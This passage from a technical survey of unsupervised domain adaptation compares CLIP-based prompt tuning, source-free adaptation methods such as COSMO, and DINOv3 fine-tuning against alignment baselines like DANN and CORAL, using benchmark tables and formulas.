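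A toy model reproduces this division of labour. Each input has an invariant part, which predicts the class in both domains with margin $m$, and $d$ spurious features, which predict it perfectly in the source but are random in the target, with standard deviation $s$. A linear classifier with weight $a$ on the invariant direction and $b$ on the spurious one has target accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a\,m}{b\,s}\right)$$

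where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. ERM learns weights in the ratio $a/b=m/\sqrt d$. With $m=0.5$, $d=20$ and $s=1$, its target accuracy is $\Phi(0.056)$, or 52%, barely better than guessing.

Self-training from that starting point makes the classifier slightly worse, because nearly half of its predicted labels are wrong and the labels follow the spurious features. Contrastive pretraining increases the invariant direction's share of the features without removing the spurious direction. The predicted labels are then accurate enough for self-training to shift the remaining weight onto the invariant direction, and accuracy approaches 100%.

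### Does invariance predict target accuracy?

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) later questioned whether more invariance is always better. When the researchers added source domains while keeping the training budget fixed, target accuracy rose at first and then fell. They attribute the fall to the requirement that features be invariant across all the source domains, which becomes stricter with each domain added. A fixed budget probably also leaves less training for each domain, which could explain part of the fall.

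Nguyen and colleagues also prove that requiring exact invariance across more domains never increases the information that the features carry about the label. They instead align only groups of domains that share useful features, and this method's accuracy held up better as they added domains. They studied domain generalization, where training uses no target images, so the results may not carry over to UDA.

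*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen network whose features for medical scans are nearly invariant to the scanner and type of scan. A model trained to outline organs from these features alone did no better than one trained on the raw scans with strong augmentation. The paper's explanation is that the features lack some information about the label that the raw scans contain, which limits how well a model can do using them alone.

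Supplying both inputs was not enough, because the model relied on the raw scan and ignored the stable features. Diaz and colleagues therefore hide random input channels during training to make the model use both inputs, and they report large gains on new domains. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) likewise adds information about the domain to the features, on the hypothesis that this makes a classifier more robust.

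Distance between the domains doesn't strongly predict transfer either. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) examined how much pretraining on one dataset helps a model learn another from a few labelled examples. Measures of distance and overlap between the two datasets correlated with the gain in accuracy at about 0.36 at most, which would explain roughly an eighth of its variation.

How well the classes separate may be more informative. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) tested adaptation on all 20 source-target pairs from five collections of chest X-rays. It used features from a frozen DenseNet-121 to measure how clearly pneumonia separates from other cases in each collection. Performance was higher when the target had better separation ($r=0.93$) and lower when the source did ($r=-0.92$).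 Comparing separation between two collections identified the better direction of transfer for all 10 pairs of collections.

The same relationships appeared without any adaptation, so they reflect the collections more than the adaptation method. The 10 comparisons also reuse the same five collections, so they are much weaker evidence than 10 independent successes. Measuring separation requires labels for the target as well, so a team with only unlabelled X-rays could not make this prediction.

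## CLIP and other image-text models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is also pretrained contrastively, but each positive pair is an image and its caption instead of two altered copies of one image. It can classify images zero-shot, using only the class names. On VisDA and Office-Home, zero-shot CLIP beats ERM and many alignment methods that start from ImageNet weights, so an adaptation method now has to beat it as well as ERM. The best methods built on CLIP still gain 2 to 6 points over zero-shot CLIP, mostly from learned prompts, training on predicted labels, and distillation. In most ablations the alignment step adds less than a point, but none of these experiments tests DANN or CORAL fairly on CLIP's image encoder.

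### Classifying from class names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce features in the same space. Its training data was 400 million images with their texts, as Li, Li and colleagues describe in *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025). For a batch of $N$ pairs with image features $v_i$ and caption features $t_i$, half of the loss is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i^\top t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(v_i^\top t_j/\tau)}$$

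where $\tau$ is a temperature. This half falls when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The other half does the same for each caption among the images.

To classify an image, a user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a truck" for every class. The text encoder turns each prompt into a feature vector $w_k$, the image encoder turns the image into $z$, and the probability of class $k$ is

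$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(w_k,z)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(w_j,z)/\tau)}$$

Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the truck prompt and 0.24 with the bus prompt, and there are no other classes. With a temperature of 0.01, the odds are $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1, in favour of a truck.

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy does not depend on the source domain. On Office-Home, CLIP with a ResNet-50 gets 51.6% on clip art whether the nominal source is art, product images or photographs, so the 12 source-target pairs have only four different zero-shot results, one for each target domain.

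### Why there are now two baselines

*AD-CLIP* (2023) reports results for zero-shot CLIP alongside older methods. On VisDA, CLIP's ResNet-101 scores 84.4%, compared with 52.4% for ERM and 57.4% for DANN on a ResNet-101 with ImageNet weights. On Office-Home, CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 72.0%, compared with 57.6% for DANN and 71.3% for SRDC. A team that can download CLIP has little reason to use a method that scores lower, although this comparison, like those with other large backbones, doesn't test alignment itself.

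ERM is still necessary as a baseline, because source labels sometimes help more than web pretraining. *Prompt-based Distribution Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe, which is a classifier trained on CLIP's frozen features using source labels. With a ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, the probe averaged 72.4% on Office-Home, almost 10 points below zero-shot CLIP. On Office-31, the probe did better, with 84.3% against 77.5% for zero-shot CLIP. Its lead was largest between Office-31's two camera domains, DSLR and webcam, which look much alike. From DSLR to webcam, the probe scored 96.5% and zero-shot CLIP scored 75.8%.

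Training on source labels can also make a good zero-shot classifier less accurate on the target. When Bai and colleagues tuned CLIP's prompts on only VisDA's labelled renderings, accuracy on photographs fell from 88.9% to 83.5%, which they attribute to overfitting the source. A method that started from this source-trained baseline and gained 3 points would still be less accurate than untuned CLIP.

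### Adapting CLIP

Most of these methods freeze both encoders and learn the prompt. They replace the words "a photo of a" with a short sequence of vectors, which training adjusts as if they were word embeddings. CoOp, the original version, learns the vectors from labelled images. DAPL gives each domain its own prompt vectors to separate domain information from class information.

AD-CLIP computes the prompt vectors from the style and content of each image. Bai and colleagues' PDA puts learned vectors in both encoders and adds a module that compares each image with typical source and target images. DAMP, from *Domain-Agnostic Mutual Prompting for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024), uses the text features to adjust the image features and vice versa. Unlike these methods, PADCLIP fine-tunes the image encoder itself, using predicted target labels with a correction for bias.

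The tables below use VisDA, Office-Home and DomainNet-126, a cleaned subset of DomainNet with 126 classes and four styles. The ResNet results use a ResNet-101 for VisDA and a ResNet-50 for the other two datasets. ERM started from weights that were not pretrained with CLIP.

| ResNet | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.1 | 52.4 | 56.3 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 72.0 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
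| DAPL | 74.5 | 86.9 | 74.8 |
| PDA | 75.3 | 86.4 | – |
| AD-CLIP | 75.9 | 87.7 | 75.2 |
| PADCLIP | 76.6 | 88.5 | – |
| DAMP | 78.2 | 88.4 | 77.5 |

| ViT-B/16 | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.5 | 72.6 | 65.7 |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 72.4 | – | – |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 82.4 | 88.9 | 82.8 |
| DAPL | 84.4 | 89.5 | 85.8 |
| PDA | 85.7 | 89.7 | – |
| AD-CLIP | 86.1 | 90.7 | 86.9 |
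| PADCLIP | 86.7 | 90.9 | – |
| DAMP | 87.1 | 90.9 | 87.6 |

A newer training recipe improved on the published ERM baseline of 46.1% on Office-Home, so CLIP's true advantage over a ResNet-50 on that dataset is smaller than 26 points.

Every adaptation method in these tables beats zero-shot CLIP on average, by 2 to 6 points with a ResNet and by 0.6 to 5 points with ViT-B/16. PADCLIP and DAMP perform about equally well on VisDA, although DAMP trains only 12% as many parameters as PADCLIP with a ResNet-101.

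Using a larger CLIP model can improve accuracy as much as adapting a smaller one. Zero-shot CLIP with ViT-L/14 scores 87.0% on Office-Home, the same as DAMP with ViT-B/16. Adaptation also helps the larger model. On Office-Home, AD-CLIP beat zero-shot CLIP by 3.9 points with ResNet-50, 3.7 with ViT-B/16 and 3.5 with ViT-L/14. Those gains removed 14%, 21% and 27% of zero-shot CLIP's errors, a growing share because zero-shot accuracy was higher with each successive model.

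#### The full DomainNet

*Multi-Prompt Alignment for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) tested CLIP with a ResNet-101 on the full DomainNet. Its method, MPA, learns a separate prompt for each source-target pair and then makes the prompts agree. The table also lists SImpAl, which had the best average among the compared adaptation methods that don't use CLIP. Every method except zero-shot CLIP could use labels from the five styles other than the target.

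| Method | Average | Photographs | Infographics | Quick drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SImpAl, without CLIP | 48.6 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 18.9 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 50.5 | 79.3 | 42.0 | 10.3 |
| Prompts learned from source labels | 50.6 | 75.8 | 41.2 | 10.0 |
| DAPL | 52.0 | 81.5 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
| MPA | 54.1 | 82.0 | 47.3 | 10.2 |

Prompts learned from the labels of five domains were only 0.1 points better than the standard prompt. Performance improved more when DAPL and MPA also used the target images.

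The averages include two extremes, infographics and quick drawings. On infographics, zero-shot CLIP scored 42.0%, higher than the 34.5% a ResNet-101 had reached after training on labelled infographics. On quick drawings it scored 10.3%, below the 13.2% published for DANN on a network with ImageNet weights, and none of the CLIP-based methods improved on zero-shot CLIP by more than 0.3 points. Most of these methods rely on CLIP's predictions for the target domain, and about nine out of ten of its predictions on quick drawings are wrong.

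### What the alignment step adds

Several of these papers describe their method as alignment, but the methods align different things. PDA picks the images in each domain that zero-shot CLIP classifies most confidently and averages their features by class. An attention module then mixes these source and target averages into the features of every image. AD-CLIP penalizes the difference between the distributions of source and target prompt features, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. DAMP has a loss meant to remove domain information from its text features. The loss pushes apart the text features for different images in the same domain, on the reasoning that whatever those images share is likely to be domain information.

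None of these losses works the way DANN's or CORAL's does, but they are the closest thing to a test of alignment on CLIP. The table lists the additions in the order the researchers made them, with the gain in points from each. PDA used ViT-B/16 and the other methods used ResNets.

| Method | Addition | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | Prompts tuned on source labels | +2.1 | −5.4 |
| PDA | Alignment module, source images | +0.4 | +1.7 |
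| PDA | Predicted target labels | +0.6 | +3.8 |
| PDA | Alignment module, target images | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| DAMP | Prompts tuned on source labels and predicted target labels | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| DAMP | Mutual adjustment of image and text | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| DAMP | Same label for strongly altered images | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| DAMP | Loss to remove domain information | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| DAMP | Confident but varied target predictions | +0.9 | +0.4 |

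In DAMP, the loss meant to remove domain information adds the least, while prompts and predicted labels supply more than half of the 6.2-point gain on Office-Home. In PDA, the alignment module adds 0.9 points in total on Office-Home and 2.4 on VisDA. On VisDA, tuning on renderings lowers accuracy below the zero-shot level, and the module's first 1.7 points reverse only part of that drop. Predicted target labels bring the model back to the zero-shot level, and the full method ends up 0.8 points above it.

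Gains of 0.2 or 0.4 points are hard to distinguish from noise. The standard deviation of AD-CLIP's accuracy across runs was 0.1 to 0.3 points, and DAPL's reported accuracy on Office-Home with the same backbone is 84.0% in one paper and 84.4% in another. The order in which components are added also matters. If Bai and colleagues had added the predicted labels before the alignment module, the module might have had less lost accuracy to recover.

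Other ablations had similar results. Removing the loss that makes MPA's prompts agree lowered the score by 0.7 points on Office-Home and by 1.5 on clip art, the hardest style. *AD-CLIP* reports a significant drop after removing either the divergence penalty or a loss that makes target predictions more confident. In *Closing the Confusion Loop* (2026), removing what the paper calls feature-space alignment lowered the score by 2%. However, this method has no source images during adaptation, so the loss cannot match source and target images directly.

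In *Enhancing Domain Adaptation through Prompt Gradient Alignment* (2024), prompts trained only on predicted target labels beat zero-shot CLIP on ImageCLEF, a small dataset with 12 classes. Adding labelled source images and a penalty on large gradients helped slightly. Adding a loss that makes the source and target gradients point in similar directions helped more clearly. This loss coordinates the two training objectives but doesn't require the features of the two domains to match.

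Matching CLIP's features to a new domain can also do harm. *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains* (2022) describes a method that changes the features of training images to resemble a new domain specified in words. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, features trained with the domain loss alone fitted the new domain well but lost class information, and accuracy was low. Using only the loss that preserves class information did not improve accuracy on the new domain either. The method needed both losses because the domain loss alone did not keep the right classes together, which is also the main weakness of DANN.

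#### No clean test of DANN or CORAL

A clean test would fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on source labels with and without a DANN or CORAL loss, using the same tuning budget, and compare both results with zero-shot CLIP. None of these papers includes that experiment.

The closest test is in the MPA paper, which evaluates MFSAN, an older method that aligns the target with each of several sources. On ImageCLEF, MFSAN scored 89.4% with an ImageNet ResNet-50 and 89.1% with CLIP's image encoder, while zero-shot CLIP scored 85.5%. MFSAN's 3.6-point gain over zero-shot CLIP with CLIP's own encoder could come from the source labels, the alignment or both, because there is no ERM result on that encoder. ImageCLEF also has only 1,800 images.

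Comparisons across different pretraining are less direct. Bai and colleagues list results for CDAN with SDAT, which smooths adversarial training, on a vision transformer without CLIP's pretraining. This combination scored 82.4% on Office-Home and 84.5% on VisDA. Zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/16 matched it on Office-Home and scored more than 4 points higher on VisDA. One of the stronger adversarial methods therefore did no better than CLIP without adaptation, but the comparison doesn't show how the same method would affect CLIP's accuracy.

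### Adapting without the source images

Source-free adaptation adapts a source-trained model using only target images, for example because a hospital cannot share its patients' scans. DANN and CORAL cannot run here because they need a batch of source images at every step. If source-free methods do as well as methods that keep the source data, directly aligning source and target images is not necessary for that level of accuracy.

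*Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DIFO++, which alternates between two steps. It first tunes CLIP's prompt so that CLIP's predictions share as much information as possible with those of the source-trained network. It then trains that network to reproduce CLIP's knowledge (distillation), with special attention to target images whose features lie between classes.

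Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *COSMO*, argue that training one model to follow the other can overwrite correct answers. Their method instead combines the two predictions into a consensus and trains both models on it. With $K$ classes, and with $H(p_m)$ as the entropy of model $m$'s prediction, the weights and the consensus are

$$w_m=\frac{\log K-H(p_m)}{\sum_n\bigl(\log K-H(p_n)\bigr)},\qquad q_k\propto\prod_m p_{m,k}^{\,w_m}$$

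The model with the more confident prediction gets more weight. For example, if the only classes are truck and bus, and the source model assigns 90% to truck while CLIP assigns 60% to bus, the source model's weight is about 0.95 and the consensus is 89% truck. COSMO recomputes the consensus as the models learn. For the images with the most certain consensus, it limits how far the consensus moves from its starting point. At the end, COSMO discards CLIP and keeps only the adapted network, which is a ResNet-101 for VisDA and a ResNet-50 otherwise.

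The next table gives results for source-free methods that use CLIP with ViT-B/32, which divides images into larger patches than ViT-B/16 and so needs less compute. ProDe and VSFOT are other recent methods, and DIFO is the earlier version of DIFO++.

| CLIP ViT-B/32 as guide | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, according to Tang and colleagues | 76.1 | 82.9 | 76.3 |
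| Zero-shot CLIP, according to Li and colleagues | 79.1 | 87.3 | 80.2 |
| DIFO | 83.1 | 90.3 | 80.0 |
| DIFO++ | 84.5 | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| ProDe | 84.5 | 91.0 | 83.9 |
| VSFOT | 85.3 | 90.6 | 82.6 |
| COSMO | 86.4 | 91.4 | 85.1 |

The two zero-shot baselines differ by 3 to 4 points for the same encoder. Differences in class names, prompts and image processing could all contribute. On DomainNet-126, DIFO++ gains 5.6 points over the lower baseline but only 1.7 over the higher one, and DIFO falls slightly below the higher one. A weak zero-shot baseline can therefore exaggerate the benefit of adaptation, as a weak ERM baseline can.

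Using CLIP's image encoder does not always improve a source-free method. Tang and colleagues reran four older source-free methods with CLIP's ViT-B/32 as the image encoder. On Office-Home, their average accuracies rose from 71.9–73.5% to 79.5–79.7%, but on VisDA, three of the four got worse. TPDS fell from 87.6% to 78.0% on VisDA, and its accuracy on knives fell from 96.3% to 12.3%. Zero-shot CLIP beats all four methods on VisDA by the higher baseline, and two of the four by the lower one.

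#### Comparison with methods that keep the source

COSMO, guided by CLIP's ViT-B/16, reached 88.4% on Office-Home, 92.0% on VisDA and 88.1% on DomainNet-126. These scores are 1.3, 1.1 and 0.5 points above the best in the earlier ViT-B/16 table, which came from methods that keep the source images.

The half-point lead on DomainNet-126 is the least certain, because the AD-CLIP and DAMP papers use a 126-class dataset called Mini-DomainNet, and the images may not be exactly the same. The results on the other two datasets are good evidence that a method can reach the top of these benchmarks without comparing source and target features.

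These results are weaker evidence that alignment is useless, because COSMO and DAMP differ in other ways. COSMO is two years newer, trains a whole ResNet while DAMP leaves its encoders frozen, and combines two separately trained models. Nobody has tested whether adding the source images and an alignment loss would raise COSMO's accuracy further.

The source labels still matter because COSMO's starting network learned from them. Li and colleagues examined Office-Home images that only one of the two initial models, the source model or CLIP, classified correctly. After one-way distillation from CLIP, the adapted network correctly classified 42.8% of the images that only the source model had got right. COSMO correctly classified 78.1% of those images, as well as 91.1% of the images that only CLIP had got right. With ViT-B/32, one-way distillation scored 81.2% on Office-Home, 5 points below COSMO,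 and on DomainNet-126 it scored only 0.1 points above zero-shot CLIP.

Adding a second image-text model may help more than finding a better way to use the first. In *Collaborative Learning with Multiple Foundation Models for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) combine CLIP with BLIP, a model that writes captions and may pick up finer details. When the two models agree on a class, the method labels the target image with that class. With CLIP and a version of BLIP, this method reached 90.7% on Office-Home and COSMO reached 92.0%. COSMO with CLIP alone reached 88.4%.

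### Do these benchmarks still test a shift?

Zero-shot CLIP never trains on VisDA's renderings, so the shift to photographs cannot explain its errors. With ViT-B/16, its accuracy is above 90% on eight of the twelve classes, but 76.7% on cars and 60.5% on trucks. The larger ViT-L/14 does worse on cars, at 69.2%. These errors may have more to do with how the dataset's labels separate similar vehicles. A method that improves on zero-shot CLIP here may be learning the dataset's class definitions, which is useful, but DANN was designed to solve a different problem.

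DomainNet has a different problem because most of its images came from the web, as did CLIP's training data. CLIP was therefore probably trained on many clip-art aeroplanes with captions that identify them. Even when the labelled source data contains no sketches or paintings, the backbone's pretraining data probably does.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much this familiarity matters in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They took LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, and removed images similar to test sets such as sketches of ImageNet classes, until the remaining images were no closer to the tests than ImageNet's own training images are. CLIP models trained on the reduced collection lost accuracy on some tests but stayed accurate overall, so near-copies of the test images cannot mainly explain CLIP's results.

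This procedure left many sketches and paintings in the training data that did not closely resemble the test images. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted LAION images by style and trained CLIP on natural photographs only. These models did much worse on drawings and other renditions, including those in DomainNet. The two results are compatible, because a network can learn what sketches look like from sketches of other objects. The follow-up's training sets were much smaller than the original CLIP's, so the size of the effect could differ for that model. But the results suggest that much of CLIP's apparent robustness to style comes from having trained on those styles.

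Teterwak and colleagues examined the same issue for domain generalization in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024). They divided DomainBed's test images by how well the pretrained model already matched each image to the name of its correct class. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method they tested struggled on the rest. This split partly separates easy images from hard ones, since an ambiguous image would also match its label poorly. The methods also had no target images during training, so UDA might do better on the difficult group. Even so, better pretraining can raise the average over all images without any progress on those the pretrained model handles poorly.

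Corrupted images, like quick drawings, are a shift that web pretraining has not removed. Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026) note in *Bridging CLIP with DINO* that zero-shot accuracy drops sharply as corruptions such as noise and blur get worse. On ImageNet images with the most severe corruptions, adapting CLIP by making its predictions more confident gave an average accuracy of only 25.2%, and many of the wrong answers had a confidence above 95%. Adding features from DINOv2, which was trained without text, made the predictions better calibrated, and the complete method beat the best CLIP-based competitor by 4.8 points.

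Geography may be a better test than style for future CLIP-based methods, since all the adaptation methods tested on GeoPlaces with an ordinary ResNet-50 did worse than ERM. *TRUST* (Litrico, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2025) uses captions instead of matching image features. It trains a text classifier on source captions, uses it to label target images from their captions, and gives less weight to a label when CLIP scores the caption as a poor match for the image. The method beat its best competitor by about 3 points on GeoNet, the benchmark that includes GeoPlaces. But it needs a caption for every target image during training. The Flickr text that accompanies some of GeoPlaces' unlabelled Asian images may name the scene outright, and a team with uncaptioned images from a new camera would have to generate captions first.

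## DINOv3 on wildlife, satellite and microscope images

*Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes DINOv3, a vision transformer that Meta pretrained on unlabelled images, with and without an alignment loss, and compares both results with the frozen backbone. None of the CLIP papers makes this comparison. On satellite images, DANN beat fine-tuning without an alignment loss by 5.7 points, but beat a small classifier on the frozen backbone by only 1.2. On wildlife photographs and microscope images, both DANN and CORAL did worse than fine-tuning alone.

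### What each method trains on

Every method starts from the same network, a ViT-L with 306 million parameters. Two of the datasets are iWildCam, with the same test cameras as WILDS, and FMoW, with the same later years as WILDS. The third comes from the Human Protein Atlas (HPA), a collection of microscope images in which fluorescent antibodies mark one protein. The model has to name the parts of the cell where that protein is found. The 94,270 source images come from 1,239 plates, the trays on which a laboratory stains and photographs a batch of cells. The target images come from 218 other plates.

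The methods differ in which weights they update and which images they use:

- Fine-tuning trains the whole network on labelled source images.
- DANN and CORAL do the same with an alignment loss, and also train on the unlabelled target test images.
- The frozen probe leaves the backbone alone and trains a classifier with 2.7 million parameters on its features.
- DINO adaptation continues the backbone's self-supervised pretraining on source images without labels, then freezes it and trains the same small classifier.
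- FINO, the method that Gardès and colleagues propose, adds metadata to DINO adaptation.

Fine-tuning and the frozen probe are both ERM, since both minimize only the classification loss on the source data. But they can give very different results, so "better than ERM" is ambiguous with a large backbone.

The alignment methods had more data than any other method. On iWildCam they also had images from the test cameras, which they did not have in the WILDS 2.0 study. Fine-tuning, DANN and CORAL used the same classifier design, augmentation and optimizer. Training stopped when the score on labelled out-of-distribution validation images no longer improved.

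| Method | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst-group accuracy | HPA, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 43.4 | 40.5 | 52.6 |
| DANN | 38.5 | 46.2 | 50.2 |
| CORAL | 38.5 | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| Frozen probe | 51.4 | 45.0 | 42.2 |
| DINO adaptation | 50.0 | 48.4 | 60.0 |
| FINO | 52.9 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

### The baseline changes the verdict

The next table gives the aligners' gains and losses in points against each form of ERM:

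| Comparison | iWildCam | FMoW | HPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN against fine-tuning | −4.9 | +5.7 | −2.4 |
| DANN against the frozen probe | −12.9 | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| CORAL against fine-tuning | −4.9 | +5.4 | −11.5 |
| CORAL against the frozen probe | −12.9 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

Against the stronger baseline on each dataset, DANN gains 1.2 points on FMoW and loses on the other two datasets. A paper that compared DANN only with fine-tuning on FMoW, or only with the frozen probe on HPA, would show a clear gain for alignment.

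Whether the probe or fine-tuning is the stronger baseline seems to depend on how closely the images resemble DINOv3's pretraining data. Gardès and colleagues note that wildlife photographs are unusually close to that data, and that long training on them damaged the pretrained features. Fluorescence images are much less similar to it. They also have four channels, while DINOv3 expects three, so the researchers built the fourth set of input filters by averaging the other three. A frozen backbone cannot adjust to that change, which may be one reason the probe did so much worse than fine-tuning on HPA.

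The gain over fine-tuning on FMoW is probably real. All three DANN runs and all three CORAL runs scored above 40.5, and the lowest scored 42.2. But fine-tuning was a weak baseline there. Training the classifier first and then the whole network raised its score to 44.1, and AutoFT, a more elaborate fine-tuning method, reached 51.8 in earlier work. The 1.2-point lead over the frozen probe could easily be chance, because DANN's accuracy on FMoW had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across runs in the WILDS 2.0 study.

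The aligners' FMoW result also did not require target images. Group DRO, which gives more weight to the years with the highest training loss, reached 46.4% using only source images. DINO adaptation reached 48.4%, also without target images.

### How well were DANN and CORAL tuned?

Gardès and colleagues tried three alignment weights for each method:

| Method | Weight | iWildCam | FMoW | HPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
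| DANN | 0.1 | 38.5 | 45.2 | 50.2 |
| DANN | 0.5 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 30.5 |
| DANN | 1.0 | 36.3 | 45.8 | 39.2 |
| CORAL | 0.01 | 38.5 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| CORAL | 0.1 | 33.0 | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| CORAL | 1.0 | 24.6 | 42.2 | 37.8 |

In all six cases, the main results use whichever of the three weights had the best test score, so a bad choice among these three cannot explain why the aligners lost. The paper states that model selection used only validation data, and the weight chosen that way may also have had the best test score every time. If test scores did influence the choice, that would have favoured the aligners.

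The range of alignment weights tried may explain some of these results. On iWildCam, both methods did best at the smallest weight, and CORAL's score rose steadily as the weight fell. Fine-tuning with no alignment loss scored 43.4. Smaller weights might therefore have closed the gap with fine-tuning, as they might have in the WILDS 2.0 study. Even if they matched fine-tuning, both methods would still be 8 points below the frozen probe.

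Reducing the weight of CORAL's penalty a hundredfold on HPA changed its score by less than 3 points and left it about 12 points below fine-tuning. If the penalty caused the whole gap, a much weaker penalty should recover some of it. The CORAL runs may have differed from fine-tuning in another way, such as the make-up of the batches. DANN's fall from 50.2 to 30.5 and partial recovery to 39.2 suggest unstable training, but there are no repeated runs to check either method's result.

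The main weaknesses of the comparison are that it lacks repeated runs for DANN and CORAL and that both are baselines in a paper that introduces a competitor. Gardès and colleagues ran FINO 5 to 8 times on each dataset except full-resolution HPA, but give no spread for the aligners. They also swept 15 metadata fields for FINO, each with two possible roles, which gave their own method more options to choose from. The aligners have no result on the paper's fourth dataset, MIMIC-CXR, because its training and test X-rays come from the same distribution, so there is no separate target to align. The experiments therefore do not test alignment between hospitals in chest X-rays.

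Even so, the wildlife result agrees with an earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that DANN lost 13 to 15 points of accuracy on iWildCam with two other large backbones.

### FINO: reversing gradients on chosen metadata

Scientific images usually come with records of when, where and how they were taken. FINO (short for "fine-tuning with no labels") uses these records to determine which information the features should keep or discard.

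It starts from DINO's self-supervised training. A student network receives one altered copy of an image and learns to match a teacher network's output on another copy. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A second loss trains the student to predict the teacher's output for hidden parts of the image. A third, SIGReg, pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions so that they do not collapse.

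For each metadata field with discrete values, such as the antibody, FINO stores one prototype per value. If $\phi(x)$ is the student's feature vector for an image, $p_m$ is the prototype for that image's value $m$, and both have length 1, the metadata loss is

$$L_{\text{meta}}(x)=-\log\frac{\exp(\phi(x)^\top p_m/\tau)}{\sum_n\exp(\phi(x)^\top p_n/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss is small when the image lies closer to its own prototype than to the others. After each step the matching prototype moves 1% of the way towards the teacher's features for that image. For continuous fields, such as the time of day, a small network predicts the value from the features instead, and the loss is its squared error.

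If the field is informative, the backbone minimizes this loss. If it is a nuisance, FINO reverses the gradient before it reaches the backbone, exactly as DANN does, and also borrows DANN's schedule for phasing the reversal in. After a fraction $s$ of training, the metadata gradient has the strength

$$\gamma(s)=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10s}}-1$$

so it starts at zero, reaches 46% after a tenth of training and 99% after half of it.

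DANN's reversed gradient removes whatever separates source from target, which can include habitat, whereas in FINO a person chooses which nuisance factor to remove. On FMoW, the final version of FINO suppresses the year and encourages the subregion. On iWildCam, it suppresses the time of day and leaves the background alone, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that habitat helps to identify animals at new cameras. It encourages the antibody on HPA and the view position on chest X-rays, and suppresses nothing on either.

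FINO adapts the backbone without labels, but it needs them to train the final classifier and to compute the validation scores used to choose which fields to encourage or suppress. It still needs fewer labels than fine-tuning. In a single-fold experiment with 1% of the HPA labels, fewer than a thousand images, FINO scored 50.9 and fine-tuning scored 29.3.

### How much the metadata adds

FINO's lead over DINO adaptation is 4.9 points on FMoW, 2.9 on iWildCam and 1.2 on HPA. Metadata may not account for all of it, because the DINO runs used an older regularizer, KoLeo, in place of SIGReg. Gardès and colleagues separated the two on low-resolution HPA images:

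| Regularizer | Without metadata | With metadata |
|---|---|---|
| KoLeo | 51.9 | 53.8 |
| SIGReg | 53.0 | 54.7 |

Metadata added 1.7 to 1.9 points and SIGReg about 1 point. The full method's score had a standard deviation of 0.7 points over ten runs, and the other three scores each come from a single run. Metadata therefore probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

The training schedule mattered at least as much on FMoW. FINO first trains its new output layers while the transformer blocks stay frozen, then trains everything. Without the first phase, it scored 47.7%, slightly below DINO adaptation without metadata. On HPA, replacing the prototypes FINO uses for metadata with an ordinary classifier lowered the score to 51.4, which was also below the score without metadata.

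FINO's results mostly support using metadata as a training signal, and only weakly support removing information adversarially by reversing gradients, the part of the method it shares with DANN. The best HPA and X-ray models use no reversal. On iWildCam, encouraging all four available metadata fields, including time of day, scored 52.7, while suppressing only time of day scored 52.9. On FMoW, encouraging all 13 fields gave no gain over DINO adaptation, but this changes much more than how the year is treated, since many of those fields describe location in overlapping ways.

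Gardès and colleagues also tried replacing the metadata with land-use labels during adaptation, and worst-group accuracy on FMoW fell from 53.3% to about 48.4%. On test images from the source distribution, all the versions scored between 72.1% and 72.8%, with FINO the lowest, so testing on held-out source data would not have revealed its advantage. On HPA, the best label-guided version was 0.2 points behind FINO, which is no real difference.

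#### When the nuisance contains the signal

Biologists often treat the plate as a pure nuisance, because every plate has its own lighting and staining. Gardès and colleagues checked this assumption on HPA by measuring how much one field reveals about another:

$$U(Y\mid X)=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of field $Y$, which measures our uncertainty about it, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. The value is 0 if $X$ gives no information about $Y$ and 1 if $X$ determines $Y$. Knowing the plate removes 99.9% of the uncertainty about the cell type, because almost every plate holds only one type, and 65% of the uncertainty about the antibody.

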